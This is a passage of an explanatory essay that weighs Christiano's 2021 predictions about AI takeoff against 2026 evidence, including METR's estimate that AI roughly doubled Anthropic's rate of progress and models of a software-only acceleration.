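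Karpathy's result is very close to a machine learning experiment from 2020 done without human input, so I count Christiano's second item as having happened, at least for experiments with a clear score. It has not happened if he meant a researcher who can also decide what is worth studying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI's *Technical primer* describes this as the general situation at AI companies. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues also suggests that AI systems still need people for this kind of judgement.

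World output is growing at about 3% a year, so the second item has come before any four-year doubling. Under Christiano's qualification, his prediction could still hold, because the doubling might be starting now. For output to double by the end of 2030, annual growth would have to be something like 3%, 10%, 22% and 45%. That would be unlike anything on record, but it is roughly what his model predicts for the years after a crossover. It should be clear by 2028 whether it is happening.

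Whether a "google-automating-google" project has happened without large outside effects depends on what counts as large. Anthropic gives much of its own research work to its models, and customers pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, yet the effect is not visible in figures for world growth. That favours Yudkowsky somewhat. But Christiano had something bigger in mind. He said that by "things get crazy" he meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research.

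### How much AI speeds up the laboratories

Early estimates of the speed-up came mostly from asking people. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. Its own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their own speed in its 2025 trial, gave the lowest figures of any group.

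Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In a poll of 130 people on its research teams that March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated the productivity gain that the extra code implied for Anthropic's researchers. Its estimates were above a factor of two, and one version gave 2.3 to 2.7. The gain could be smaller if the AI's code was padded or much of it was hardly worth writing.

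Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic put the overall speed-up from Mythos Preview at "well short of" double. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly argued that researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

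By autumn the estimates were higher. METR sent staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, to work at Anthropic from August to the end of October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- On Anthropic's internal capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
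- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes had probably played a part in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

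Faster progress on a capability index does not by itself show that AI is causing the speedup. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models began in 2024, when AI was contributing much less to research. METR's attribution of the speedup to AI therefore matters more than its 1.9 figure, and it is also the part of METR's claim with the least published support.

If both figures are right, though, Anthropic is close to Christiano's crossover point. AI would account for 80% of an extra 0.9, so it would add about 0.72 times what the laboratory would achieve without it. With that value in the equation above, the doublings run out in about 15 months. The subtitle of Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly puts superintelligence within a year on a "naive extrapolation", and Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,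 gives a similar estimate for full recursive self-improvement. Both call the extrapolation naive, and mine is no better, because it assumes that new ideas never get harder to find.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold much like Christiano's "2x as good at further AI progress". The company reaches it when capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

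### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra argued that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Her reasoning has three steps.

Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to make up the whole difference, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not explain all of it.)

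Better methods come from both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times as much labour. She compares this to researchers living ten days for each day that passes outside. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 with the company's internal models, though such reports have a poor record.

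Anthropic had estimated earlier in the year that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was then seeing, which suggests researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that such a speed-up would much more than double progress. The gap between Cotra's number and Anthropic's may be due to the weight given to labour. If methods must improve three times as fast and labour has a weight of 0.5, researchers must work 3^(1/0.5), or 9, times as fast. With a weight of 0.3, they must work 3^(1/0.3), or about 39, times as fast. Nobody has measured that weight well, so evidence that staff are four times as productive can look alarming or fairly minor, depending on the weight assumed.

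### Whether software alone could keep accelerating

Christiano's fastest scenario was a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods while the number of chips stays about the same. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this scenario depends on whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. If it would, each improvement lets the same chips do enough extra research to produce the next improvement at least as quickly.

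Economists' models of research write the answer as r = λ/β. Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. If AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table starts every case with a doubling of six months and, except in the first row, sets λ at 0.6:

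| Returns to research | First three doublings, in months | Months to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's sequence (λ = 1, β = 0) | 6, 3, 1.5 | 12 |
| r = 1.5 | 6, 5.2, 4.5 | 35 |
| r = 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 60 |
| r = 0.8 | 6, 6.7, 7.4 | 100 |

Christiano's sequence therefore requires that ideas get no harder to find. That is a very strong assumption, and he offered the sequence only as a rough guess. Even if r is well above 1, the acceleration could take three years instead of one. If r is below 1, progress may still be quick by ordinary standards, but it slows down unless people keep adding chips.

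Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r at somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and above 1 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, gave about a 60% chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

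The main argument against a software-only acceleration is that ideas need testing. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that laboratories use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and only 10% for experiments. An AI system doing research has to run on the same chips. If its ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the article argues, a laboratory should spend the computing power on experiments rather than run any copies of it.

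This is a good argument against just multiplying average researchers. It is weaker against an AI that predicts which experiments will work better than people do, and the article accepts that such an AI may come soon. METR's findings also count somewhat against the argument, since Anthropic apparently sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck could still appear at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up.

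In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much software matters compared with hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that having twice the hardware was worth a lead of about three months. Christiano guessed a year, and expected the computing power needed for a FOOM to fall by less than half each year. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months, which is between the two guesses and slightly closer to Christiano's.

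### Christiano's views after 2021

Christiano restated his position in June 2022, in a post listing where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. He thought AI improving itself would most likely look like AI doing research the way people do. He expected systems to get better at this gradually, so he did not consider being smart enough to improve itself a crucial threshold for an AI. Yudkowsky seemed to him to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI made superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research, and Christiano considered this mostly unjustified.

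In the same post, Christiano warned people who find his view comforting that most people greatly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. He expected this to take years, not decades, and saw a real chance of it taking only months. In October 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output. In April 2024, he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

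Christiano's description of how AI would improve itself has held up well. Agents at AI companies write code, run experiments and fix broken equipment, much as junior researchers do, and the most helpful models are closely related to ones anyone can rent. His predicted order of events has held up less well. METR estimates that AI may already be adding nearly as much to one leading laboratory's progress as its people do, while the four largest technology companies' planned investment for 2026 is about 0.5% of world output. He had expected the hardware and software industry to be at least 20 times that share by the time AI took the lead. If METR's estimate is right, the world looks more like the fastest takeoff he thought plausible than the one he thought likely.
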